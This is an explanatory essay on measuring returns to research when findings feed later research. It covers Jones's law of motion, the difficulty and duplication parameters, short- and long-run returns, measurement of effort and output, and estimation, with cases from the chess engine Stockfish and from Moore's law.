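# Measuring the returns to research when its outputs become inputs to later research

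## What a return to research means when findings feed later research

The return to research is the extra progress that comes from extra research effort. Governments, companies and foundations need some idea of it to set research budgets. Economists who study long-run growth need it too, because in most modern theories research is the source of rising living standards. Effort means the quantity of research inputs, such as researchers, equipment and computing, after adjusting for price. Progress can mean, for example, higher crop yields, more transistors on a chip, or a chess program that needs less computing to play at a given strength.

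The return to research is harder to define than the return to most goods, because findings stay in use and later researchers build on them. A year of research therefore changes the conditions for research in every later year. By contrast, a bakery that buys a second oven can count the additional loaves, and the loaves it sells on Monday do not affect how hard it is to bake on Tuesday.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, traced the difference to nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of a design does not limit anyone else's. In Romer's model, a new design lets a firm make a new product and also adds to the stock of knowledge that every researcher draws on. The inventor of a widget can patent it and stop others from selling it, but cannot stop another inventor from studying the patent and learning something useful for a different device. Economists call this unpaid benefit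 a spillover. Unlike a design or a theorem, a researcher's skill can be applied to only one problem at a time and is lost when the researcher dies.

### The law of motion

Putting a number on the return takes an equation for how the stock of knowledge grows. The usual one goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this law of motion as

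(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the knowledge stock, the accumulated result of research, measured in units of the efficiency or productivity it makes possible. In one case that Erdil and colleagues study, the open-source chess engine Stockfish, A rises when the program needs less computation to reach the same playing strength. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A. On the right, I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

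The exponent λ is the return to simultaneous effort, the percentage by which the growth rate of A immediately rises when effort rises by one percent. Economists call this kind of ratio of percentage changes an elasticity. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gave duplication as a reason to expect λ to be less than 1, since people who work on the same problems at the same time will sometimes find the same things.

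The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, measures how strongly progress slows as the knowledge stock A grows. When β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, unless effort rises to compensate. A negative β means progress gets easier as A grows.

When β is between 0 and 1, "ideas are getting harder to find" means that as the stock of knowledge grows, the same research effort adds a smaller percentage to it each year, even though the amount added is larger. Jones writes the amount of new knowledge per year, dA/dt, as proportional to A^φ, where φ is 1 − β. The exponent φ combines two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more effective, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, but researchers may also find the most obvious ideas first, as in a pond where each fish is harder to catch than the last. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5, so a stock four times as large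 doubles the new knowledge that the same effort produces in a year but halves the growth rate. A larger stock reduces the amount of new knowledge from the same effort only when β exceeds 1, because the second effect then outweighs the first.

Romer's model is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate is then θ times effort, so a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at a fixed rate for ever, and permanently doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the assumption as convenient and as consistent with recent history, in which he saw no evidence that research opportunities were diminishing.

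Jones argued in 1995 that the record of industrialized economies contradicts the prediction that more research brings faster growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this mismatch in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States rose by a factor of 23, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, which they define as productivity growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41.

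Duplication can also make research productivity fall, so a fall does not prove that β is positive. With β = 0 and λ = 0.4, a 23-fold rise in effort would raise growth only 3.5-fold, so growth per unit of effort would drop sharply. But duplication cannot make growth itself decline. As long as λ is above zero, more effort raises growth unless something else offsets it, and a positive β is the obvious candidate.

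In the late 1990s, several economists proposed a way around this conclusion. They suggested that a growing economy might spread its researchers over more and more product lines, while research effort and growth within each line stay constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual technologies and found the same pattern there. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of their study as in the early 1970s.

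The evidence from patents is less consistent. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, a comparison of patenting across rich countries, found that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its own stock of ideas, which amounts to β = 0. But research productivity was constant or falling relative to the world's stock of ideas. The paper also found only a weak link between patents and overall productivity growth. So β depends on what A measures and whose knowledge it includes, and applying a value from one field or country to another requires justification.

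### Three routes from output back to input

Findings feed later research most directly by adding to the stock of knowledge. Romer gives the example of an engineer who has the same years of education as an engineer a century earlier but gets more done because of the design problems others have solved in between. The parameter β already includes this benefit, net of the loss from easy ideas having been used up.

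Results can also serve as research tools. A faster chip runs the simulations that engineers use to design its successor. The effect is to make a given budget go further, so it belongs with effort in the equation. Let m, the tool feedback, be the percentage by which effective research effort rises when A rises by one percent. Effective effort is then A^m × I, and the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (A^m I)^λ = θ A^(−(β − λm)) I^λ

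Tools offset part of the growing difficulty, so the net difficulty parameter is β − λm. The distinction between this route and the knowledge stock is therefore partly an accounting choice. An economist who fits the law to past counts of staff and money estimates the net parameter, which already includes the contribution of that period's tools. Adding m separately would count those tools twice. But if tools have since become much more useful for research, the fitted estimate is out of date and too pessimistic.

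In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that speed up AI research, and they distinguish two feedback loops. Both involve algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. One loop runs directly from A to further improvements in A. The other runs from A to the capabilities of AI systems, and from those capabilities to research. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak.

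Money is the remaining route. Good results attract students, grants and investors, and products based on them bring in revenue. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing and more data. They add that the loop also works inside a single firm, whose growing revenue buys more chips. Money changes I, the effort that goes into the law of motion, but not the law itself. This matters when adding up costs and benefits, because better knowledge and better tools come free with the finding, while somebody has to pay for the larger budget. Because success brings in money for more research, effort in most historical records has followed success as well as caused it, which makes the parameters hard to estimate.

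### Short-run and long-run returns

Because of the feedback, research has at least two returns, and they can differ a great deal. The cleanest place to see this is a balanced growth path, a state in which effort and the knowledge stock both grow at constant rates. For the growth rate of A to hold steady, the rise in I^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). In terms of growth rates, λ g_I = β g_A, where g_I is the growth rate of effort and g_A that of knowledge. Rearranging,

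g_A = (λ/β) g_I = r g_I

The return to research effort, r = λ/β, is the percentage by which A rises in the long run when effort rises permanently by one percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so r = 0.8, and that A grows at 20 percent a year. Sustaining that rate requires effort to grow at 25 percent a year. If effort then doubles and stays at twice its old path, the growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32 percent, from 20 to 26.4 percent a year. As A pulls ahead of its old path, the next steps get harder and growth drifts back toward 20 percent. The level of A remains higher, ending up at 2^0.8 times its old path, a gain of 74 percent.

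| Years after a lasting doubling of effort | Growth rate of A (percent a year) | A compared with its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4 | no gain yet |
| 1 | 25.6 | +6% |
| 5 | 23.4 | +27% |
| 10 | 22.0 | +44% |
| 20 | 20.7 | +63% |
| 40 | 20.1 | +73% |
| Eventually | 20.0 | +74% |

A government that judged the policy after five years would see little more than a third of the eventual gain, but if it projected the first year's growth rate forward, it would expect far too much.

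Jones calls this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. In his model, the share of people who work in research affects the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles (2026)* finds the same distinction in a newer model, where research intensity mainly affects levels and population growth determines the long-run growth rate. In Romer's case, by contrast, β = 0, so the growth rate never falls back, the gain compounds without limit, and r is infinite.

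The approach in the table is smooth because of the equation used. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation collapses. Knowledge then declines, ideas become easier to produce again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. Jones's law rules out this cycle because A can never fall while effort is positive. This omission is more serious in fields where knowledge is lost or goes out of date quickly.

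Tool feedback raises the long-run return. It replaces β with β − λm, so the return becomes λ/(β − λm), or r/(1 − rm). With an illustrative m of 0.5, the return rises from 0.8 to 1.33, and a lasting doubling of effort eventually multiplies A by 2.5 instead of 1.74. If rm exceeds 1, progress can speed up without any growth in effort, which is the case that worries people about AI research.

### What a one-off burst of effort does

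Few funders can double a field's effort for ever. Most pay for something temporary, such as a three-year grant or a single large project. To follow a temporary change one has to solve the law of motion. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) (dA/dt) = θ I^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time T, as Erdil and colleagues do, gives

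A(T)^β = A(0)^β + βθ ∫ I^λ dt

When β is above zero, A^β works like a running total. Each year adds an amount that depends only on that year's effort, and nothing is ever subtracted.

If effort stays constant, the total grows linearly, so with β = 0.5 knowledge eventually grows with the square of time. It grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. When λ is below 1, doing the same work in less time adds less to the total. At λ = 0.4, putting ten years' worth of effort into one year adds about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary year, whereas spreading it over ten years adds ten times as much.

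Now return to the balanced growth path of the example and double effort for one year only, after which effort goes back to its old path. The burst adds a fixed amount to A^β. Meanwhile the total to which it was added keeps growing, at β times the growth rate of A, which here is 0.5 × 20 = 10 percent a year. A fixed amount is a shrinking share of a growing total, so the proportional gain in A fades at about 10 percent a year too. The half-life is

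ln 2 / (β g_A) = 0.693 / 0.10 ≈ 7 years

When the burst ends, A is about 6 percent above its old path. The gain falls to about 3 percent after seven years and 1.5 percent after fourteen. Measured in time, the field is about three and a half months ahead of its old path when the burst ends, and less than two months ahead seven years later.

The proportional gain fades, even though no knowledge is lost, because the burst brought forward discoveries that the field would otherwise have made later, and left researchers facing harder problems sooner. With β at 0.5, the absolute gap between the two paths of A keeps widening, by about 10 percent a year, because A grows faster than the percentage gain shrinks. Whether the proportional or the absolute gain matters depends on how benefits relate to A. If each 1 percent increase in A is worth the same at any level of A, the value of the burst fades away.

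Tools make the gain fade more slowly. With m at 0.5, the net difficulty parameter is 0.3, and at the same growth rate the gain's half-life rises from 7 years to nearly 12. In Romer's case the gain never fades. The gain also lasts longer if the burst impresses other funders enough to keep effort above its old path, but then part of the gain should be attributed to the later funding.

The fading of a burst also explains the formula for r. A lasting rise in effort is a one-year burst repeated every year. In the example, each year of one percent extra effort adds λ g_A, or 0.08 percent, to A, and each of those gains then fades at β g_A, or 10 percent a year. The gains accumulate until each year's addition equals the amount that fades, which happens when A is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 percent higher than it would have been without the extra effort. The growth rate g_A cancels from this ratio, leaving λ/β.

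### What a funder needs and what a growth theorist needs

To work out how fast knowledge can grow in the long run, a growth theorist needs r and the growth rate of effort. Given r, the separate values of λ and β can mostly be ignored, because they affect only how quickly an economy settles down after a change. Conveniently, r is the easiest of the parameters to estimate, since on a balanced growth path it equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input.

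A funder can't judge a grant from r alone. A grant raises research effort temporarily, and its value depends on how much it adds at first, which is λ times the field's growth rate, and on how fast that addition fades, which is β times the growth rate. Compare the field in the example with a second field that has λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Both have r = 0.8 and grow at 20 percent a year. One percent of extra effort for a year adds twice as much to A in the second field, but the half-life of the gain is three and a half years instead of seven. Over an unlimited horizon, the total gains are equal. Over the first five years, the second field delivers about 60 percent more, so a funder who wants results soon has good reason to care which field it is funding, even though the long-run returns are the same.

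## Choosing measures of research effort and output

To estimate λ, β or r, an economist needs one data series for effort and another for output. Economists usually have to construct both, and errors in either can distort even the simplest estimate of r, which is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. If measured effort grows twice as fast as real effort, the estimate of r is half the true value.

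### Counting effort

The most direct measure of effort is a head count of researchers. The count requires some guesswork because long-running labour surveys record people's occupations but not how much of their work is research. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) counted Americans in occupations that tend to involve research, such as scientists, engineers, technicians and computer specialists. A programmer who maintains a payroll system therefore counts as much as one who designs a new compiler.

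Measuring research effort by spending gives more weight to better-paid people and includes their equipment. But part of any rise in spending is a rise in pay, so economists often divide spending by a wage. For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues divided investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, which gives the number of such men the money could have hired. "Intellectual property products" is a category in the national accounts that includes software, books and films as well as research.

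Growiec and colleagues calculated how fast several measures grew in the United States between 1968 and 2019. The last column of the table shows the r that each measure would imply if output had grown 1.5 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Measure of effort | Growth (percent a year) | Implied r (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in research occupations | 2.10 | 0.71 |
| Spending divided by research wages | 2.45 | 0.61 |
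| Spending adjusted for inflation | 3.32 | 0.45 |
| Stock of research capital | 3.39 | 0.44 |

The two spending measures differ only because research wages rose 0.85 percent a year faster than prices, which adds up to a gap of more than 50 percent over 51 years. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009), a review of the econometric literature, found that the choice of price index seldom matters much. That finding can hold despite the large gap because a price index common to all firms cancels out when a study compares them in the same year, but not in a long national series.

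Even after the wage correction, spending can overstate growth in research effort. Erdil and colleagues report an argument from Ekerdt and Wu (2023) that the last researcher a field hires may be less productive than the average one. Suppose a field doubles its budget and wages rise by 20 percent as employers compete for staff. The money then pays for 67 percent more people. If the newcomers are 70 percent as productive as the incumbents, effort rises by only 47 percent. Dividing spending by wages corrects for the higher pay, but it corrects for the newcomers' lower productivity only if they earn proportionately less.

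The estimate of r also depends on whose effort is counted. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow group usually grows faster while a field is young, because it starts from almost nothing. If, for example, a core group grows from 10 people to 100 in a decade (23 percent a year) while the wider community grows from 1,000 to 2,000 (7 percent a year), the same record of progress gives an r more than three times as high with the broad measure. The narrow count leaves out people whose ideas the core group borrowed, while the broad count includes many who contributed nothing to chess.

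Sometimes there is no workable way to decide which research to count. Bloom and colleagues had a good record of the falling price of light, but they dropped the case because the research behind the decline ranged from electric generators to LEDs and they did not know how to add it up.

Patents are a poor measure of effort. A change in the law can make firms file many more patents without doing any more research. Measured effort then jumps while progress stays the same, so the estimate of λ comes out too low.

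### When equipment counts as an input

Dividing spending by wages treats a laboratory as if it were a certain number of extra researchers. Growiec and colleagues instead treated research capital, such as computing facilities and telescopes, as a separate input. They estimated how easily researchers and capital can replace each other, using US data from 1968 to 2019 and patent applications as the output.

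Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to researchers changes when their relative price changes by one percent. They estimate it at 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means each input is of limited use without more of the other. If the elasticity is 0.75 and capital has a weight of one third, the value they assumed in their main estimate, then doubling both researchers and capital doubles output. Doubling researchers alone raises output by 56 percent, and increasing researchers alone tenfold raises it less than fourfold.

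Growiec and colleagues estimate that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1.1 percent a year, while that of capital moved in a long wave. Research productivity as a whole showed no downward trend. They conclude that finding ideas has come to require more equipment, which had become relatively scarce, rather than become harder in general. If they are right, a funder would often do better to buy equipment than to hire researchers.

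There are two reasons for caution. First, their capital stock is built from the national accounts' figures for R&D investment, which largely reflect what research costs, including salaries. The stock is therefore partly a record of past researchers' pay, and a poorer measure of telescopes and computers than its name suggests. Second, the result in the patent data depends on how output is measured. Patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year over the period, but the law of motion is about proportional growth, and applications per researcher as a share of patents in force fell by 1.3 percent a year. They report broadly similar results with two other output measures, so patents can't be the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that research productivity falls in the patent data only when output is measured as a proportion of the existing stock of patents.

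### Measuring output

Patents are a convenient measure because patent offices have long counted them by field. But a patent may protect a trivial change or a whole industry, and firms' willingness to file varies over time. Counting citations gives more weight to patents and papers that later researchers used, which is close to what a study of feedback is meant to measure. But citations take years to accumulate, so they understate the value of recent work, and a finding of the same value receives more citations in a growing field.

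Product performance is a more tangible measure, in units such as bushels per acre, transistors on a chip or years of life, but the scale is hard to choose. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in seeds by the percentage growth of yields, but in medicine they counted the years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that one can get any answer by switching scales. They calculate that the productivity of medical research between 1975 and 2006 fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas.

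Erdil and colleagues offer a rule that narrows the choice of A. It should be a quantity that would eventually grow exponentially if effort did, because the law of motion fits such quantities. If exponentially growing effort adds a constant number of years to life expectancy each year, then A should be the exponential of life expectancy, whose growth rate is the number of years gained per year. Bloom and colleagues could use this reasoning to defend counting years. But a β for medicine on that scale is in different units from a β for crop yields measured in percentages, so their sizes are not comparable.

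For a whole economy, the usual measure of research output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Economists infer TFP from a model, so the estimate changes when the model does. Suppose output and capital grow by 3 percent a year, hours worked grow by 1 percent, and labour has a weight of 0.65. TFP then grows by 1.3 percent a year. If the model is changed to account for better schooling, which makes each hour of work 0.5 percent more productive every year, TFP growth falls to just under 1 percent and the apparent return to research falls by a quarter.

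Real disputes can be larger than that. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth since 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and the other close to zero. The estimates differ mainly because they use different figures for China's output in 1978. TFP also reflects changes unrelated to research, such as customers moving from one firm to another. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, a period in which the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. That is a good reason not to treat ten years of TFP as a record of invention. It is weaker evidence against using TFP over much longer periods, when booms and recessions partly average out. But Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, so even half a century may not be long enough.

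Measured gains in software efficiency also depend on the task and its size, because a better algorithm may save far more computing on a large problem than on a small one. This is true whether researchers fix a task and a score and track how much computing programs need to reach that score, or fit a model that predicts performance from resources and use it to estimate an average gain.

Official prices can also hide progress. If a computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, the price alone will show no gain. Hall and colleagues describe a study by Griliches that compared research spending with productivity growth across American industries between 1973 and 1989 and found a return of 35.7 percent. The return fell to 13.4 percent when he excluded the computer industry, the only one whose price index accounted for quality. With computers still excluded, it rose to 34.8 percent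 after he corrected the semiconductor and drug figures for quality.

### Building a stock from past spending

Studies of firms rarely have a direct measure of A. Since Griliches set out the approach in 1979, most have built a substitute from past research spending, with the formula

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t − 1) + R(t)

R is research spending in year t, adjusted for price changes, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock that stops being useful each year. The starting stock is the first year's spending divided by the sum of δ and the growth rate of spending. This is the stock a firm would have if its spending had always grown at that rate.

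Economists often call K knowledge capital, but it measures what a firm spent on research regardless of what its researchers found, so it can't replace A as a measure of output. By construction, K grows at the rate R/K − δ. Apart from the depreciation term, this is the law of motion with λ and β both equal to 1. Estimating r from K would therefore give 1 even if the firm's researchers had never discovered anything.

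The usual value of the depreciation rate, δ, is 15 percent a year, which Griliches adopted in his early work. Hall and colleagues list direct estimates between 10 and 36 percent, with drug companies near the bottom of the range and electrical firms at the top. A single firm's research loses value mostly because competitors copy or overtake it. Society still has the knowledge, so a rate that suits a firm may be much too high for a whole field.

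The choice of δ hardly affects one common estimate, the elasticity of a firm's output with respect to K. If spending grows at a steady rate g, K is roughly R/(g + δ), so a different δ multiplies the whole series by a constant and doesn't alter its percentage changes. But δ does affect the estimated return on each dollar of K. For example, a hypothetical firm has an elasticity of 0.1, annual output of $2 billion and research spending of $100 million that grows by 5 percent a year. If δ is 15 percent, K is $500 million and an extra dollar of K yields 40 cents a year, or 25 cents after depreciation. If δ is 25 percent, K is $333 million and the yield is 60 cents, or 35 cents after depreciation.

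Some studies avoid building a stock of knowledge by comparing productivity growth directly with research spending as a share of output. This assumes that knowledge does not depreciate (δ = 0). But much of a firm's research spending only replaces knowledge that has lost its value, so the method overstates the amount of new knowledge and understates the return on it. When spending grows by 10 percent a year and true depreciation is 15 percent, Hall and colleagues calculate that the true return before depreciation is 2.5 times the estimate. They add that other researchers seem to have overlooked this bias.

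Research also takes time to produce results. In a survey of companies that Hall and colleagues cite, 45 percent said a new product typically appeared one to two years after development began, and 40 percent said two to five. Another study found that productivity responded to basic science after 10 to 30 years. Researchers can seldom estimate the lag from the data, because firms change their research budgets slowly. In one large American sample, the logarithm of a firm's spending had a correlation of 0.99 with its value the year before, which makes the effects of this year's spending almost impossible to separate from those of last year's. Assuming the wrong lag causes large errors when a field's budget has just tripled, but little error while effort grows at a steady rate, because effort three years ago is then a fixed fraction of effort today and θ absorbs the difference.

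### Counting the same researchers twice

A firm's research budget pays for people, equipment and materials. The people and equipment also appear in its ordinary figures for labour and capital, so they are counted twice unless they are removed from those figures. Suppose a firm with 100 employees, 10 of them researchers, hires 10 more researchers and later produces 10 percent more with the same production staff. Its total head count has also risen 10 percent. With a labour weight of 0.7, a calculation based on total head count attributes about 7 percentage points of the growth to labour and only 3 to research, although research produced all 10.

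Hall and colleagues cite a study of French firms that shows a bias in this direction. Without the correction, its estimate of the elasticity of output with respect to research was substantially too low. Some economists have treated the uncorrected figure as an excess return, meaning what research yields beyond the normal return on its staff and equipment. Hall and colleagues report that Schankerman (1981) showed this reading is not generally correct, because the bias depends on how the measurement errors vary with research spending. A separate error arises because accountants usually deduct research as a current expense, which leaves the new knowledge out of the firm's value added and can bias the estimate in either direction.

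National TFP figures leave out part of what research achieved if the statistical agency counts research as capital and subtracts its contribution. Bloom and colleagues therefore added that contribution back into the official US series before comparing the series with research effort.

### Moore's law as a worked case

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to steady growth of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues used this growth rate as their measure of research output. They measured effort as the research spending of the main semiconductor firms divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. The 18-fold rise in effort mentioned earlier is the change in this measure between 1971 and 2014. Since effort rose while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, research productivity fell by about 6.8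 percent a year.

The return is still not low. Transistor counts grew at 35 percent and research effort at 6.8 percent, so the simple ratio gives an r of about 5. Transistor counts are also the most favorable measure of progress in chips. According to the blog Nintil, they kept rising exponentially while other measures slowed, so a different measure would probably show research productivity falling faster.

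The effort measure is less robust. An early draft of the paper put the rise in effort at more than 75-fold. Guzey and colleagues point out that the published 18-fold figure includes all of the key firms' research, although only about 10 percent of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues excluded research on things other than semiconductors, the rise was 8-fold. Over the same 43 years, and with the same transistor data, a 75-fold rise would imply an r of about 3.5 and an 8-fold rise an r of about 7.

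In a hypothetical exercise, Guzey and colleagues show how further assumptions could remove the remaining 8-fold increase in the number of researchers required. If half of today's semiconductor research has nothing to do with transistor density, the increase is only 4-fold. If the best people also left for software and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. And if old, bureaucratic firms make researchers half as effective, the effort needed has fallen by half. They say they find it implausible, however, that the required number of researchers stayed constant.

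These steps deserve different weight. The fall from 18 to 8 rests on data. The loss of talent is an extrapolation from studies of mathematically gifted children, and Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by a wage already allows for it, since weaker researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who soon afterwards co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, when the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500. Their reply is reasonable, and close to the point Ekerdt and Wu make about the last researcher hired. Bureaucracy lowers the actual return on research spending, so it is not an error in the effort measure. If large firms waste half of their researchers' time, money spent there returns less, whether or not ideas have become harder to find.

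Guzey and colleagues also object to the units. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. In their reply, an appendix to the critique, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper is about whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. They ask whether anyone believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their reply is convincing about the direction of the change, but it does not settle whether the increase was 18-fold or 8-fold, and an estimate of r depends on the size of the increase.

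### Checks before estimating

A first step is to list everyone who could have caused the measured progress and compare that list with the people counted in the effort series. If the two differ and no one can say which boundary is right, it is sensible to estimate r with both a narrow and a broad measure of effort and publish both results, which often differ by more than the statistical margin of error. It is also sensible to report results for different reasonable lags, depreciation rates and price indexes when the data don't show which is right. If the output series comes from a statistical office, its documentation should show whether the office has already subtracted a contribution from research.

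At a minimum, according to Erdil and colleagues, the effort series should predict output better than no effort series at all. To test this, one fits the law of motion twice, once with λ free and once with λ set to zero, which removes effort and makes growth depend only on A. The version with λ free always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter. A likelihood ratio test checks whether it fits better by more than chance would explain, by comparing how probable the observed data are under each version. A further safeguard is to fit both versions to the first 80 percent of the record and compare how well they predict the rest.

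Many effort measures fail this test. Erdil and colleagues found that the chess data passed, with a p-value of 0.004, but that the American productivity data did not, with a p-value of 0.13. A measure may fail even if research has an effect, either because it measures effort badly or because effort grew so smoothly that its influence can't be distinguished from a trend. But a series that fails provides little evidence that effort drives progress, so anyone who computes r from it has to justify a positive λ on other grounds.

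## Estimating the return from records of effort and output over time

The next step is to find the values of θ, λ and β that make the law of motion fit the effort and output series. Erdil and colleagues survey four methods. Dividing one growth rate by the other takes only a few numbers and simple arithmetic. Log-linear regression and maximum likelihood need many readings of both series. Bayesian updating can work from a single reading, but the answer then depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

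Each pair of successive readings of A, together with the effort spent between them, gives one equation in the three unknowns. If progress were regular, four readings would be enough. Real progress is irregular, and describing the irregularity takes at least one more parameter, so the practical minimum is five readings. Even a long record can be too little to estimate the unknowns, as the American productivity data will show.

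### Dividing the growth rates

The ratio of output growth to effort growth equals r on a balanced growth path. To see what happens off the path, take logarithms of the law of motion,

log g_A = log θ − β log A + λ log I

and differentiate with respect to time:

(1/g_A)(dg_A/dt) = λ g_I − β g_A

On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and g_A/g_I = λ/β = r.

When a field is off the path and β is positive, the same equation gives the direction of the error. The ratio overstates r when progress is slowing, because the left side is then negative and β g_A is larger than λ g_I, and it understates r when progress is speeding up. If effort is constant, g_I is zero but the field still makes progress, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true return is.

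Erdil and colleagues tried the method on two long records. The first is the series that Bloom and colleagues built for the United States. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27.

The second record covers the chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each new version improves the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent savings in computing, counting every 100 Elo points as a halving of the computing needed. They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the project's platform for trying out proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the ratio is 2.4.

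Maximum likelihood estimation on the same chess data gives an r of only 0.83. A lasting doubling of effort would eventually make the program more than five times as efficient under the higher estimate, but less than twice as efficient under the lower one.

The ratio goes wrong here because Stockfish was not on a balanced growth path. With the parameters from the likelihood fit, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, far below the 55 percent in the record. Efficiency grew faster than that because it was still catching up to the level that the testing effort could support. Under the law of motion, a departure from the balanced path fades at a rate of λ g_I, which is about 9 percent a year, or a half-life of nearly eight years. The starting point therefore still affects the estimate after eleven years of data. With a larger λ, the latest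 effort would outweigh all earlier effort, and Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio then works well whenever effort keeps rising.

An analyst who already has a value for λ can find β without a balanced path. Since A^β rises by βθ times the sum of I^λ, three readings of A are enough. Suppose effort is constant and efficiency doubles in the first five years. If efficiency after ten years is 4 times its starting level, β is 0; if it is 3.5 times, β is about 0.34; and if it is only 3 times, β is 1. Modest errors in the last reading would therefore change the estimate of β a great deal.

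Bloom and colleagues used a related shortcut. They assumed that λ is 1 and divided the logarithm of the fall in research productivity by the logarithm of the rise in A. For the United States, this gave a β of 3.1 and hence an r of 0.32. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the approximation is off by only a few percent here, but they advise against it because the exact equation is available and the approximation can fail badly with noisy data.

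### Log-linear regression

With many readings, an analyst can estimate λ and β together instead of assuming one of them. The law of motion becomes a straight-line relationship once it is in logarithms, so ordinary regression will do. For an interval from t₁ to t₂, the equation is

log[log(A₂/A₁) / (t₂ − t₁)] ≈ log θ − β log A₁ + λ log Ī

A₁ and A₂ are the readings of A at the start and end of the interval, and Ī is average effort during it. The left side is the logarithm of the average growth rate. Least squares gives the values of θ, λ and β that minimize the sum of squared errors. The estimate of λ comes from intervals in which effort was unusually high or low for the level of A.

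The intervals have to be short because the equation replaces the average of I^λ with a power of average effort, which is accurate only if effort changes little within each interval. But A is more likely to have stayed flat or fallen over a shorter interval, and the left side is then undefined because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell for several years around 1980, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression on that data.

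A few years of very slow growth can also dominate the fit, because on a logarithmic scale 0.1 percent growth is further from a normal 2 percent than 20 percent is. Longer intervals reduce the influence of these years, but they leave fewer observations and make the approximation for effort less accurate.

### When effort and output grow in step

A more serious problem for every method in this section is that effort and output in many fields have both grown at fairly steady rates for decades, and it is almost impossible to estimate λ and β separately from such a record.

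Suppose, for illustration, that A grows by exactly 20 percent a year and effort by exactly 25 percent. Starting from A₀ and I₀, the law of motion then predicts a growth rate of

θ A₀^(−β) I₀^λ e^((0.25λ − 0.20β)t)

The prediction must equal 20 percent in every year, so the exponent must be zero and λ/β = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Nothing else in the record restricts the two parameters, because θ can take whatever value makes the constant equal 20 percent. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.5, a λ of 0.8 with a β of 1, and a λ of 4 with a β of 5 all fit perfectly, and another fifty years of the same growth would not help to choose among them.

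Setting both λ and β to 0 also fits the record. Effort would then have no influence, and A would have grown by 20 percent a year anyway. So we can estimate r from the record only if we assume that λ is above zero.

In real data the two series never move exactly together, but they can come close, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if the logarithms of effort and output have a correlation of ρ, a sample of n observations is equivalent to only n(1 − ρ²) observations for telling λ and β apart. In the American data the correlation is 0.974, so 1 − ρ² is about 0.05 and the 67 annual observations are equivalent to about 3. The standard errors of λ and β are more than four times as large as they would be without the correlation.

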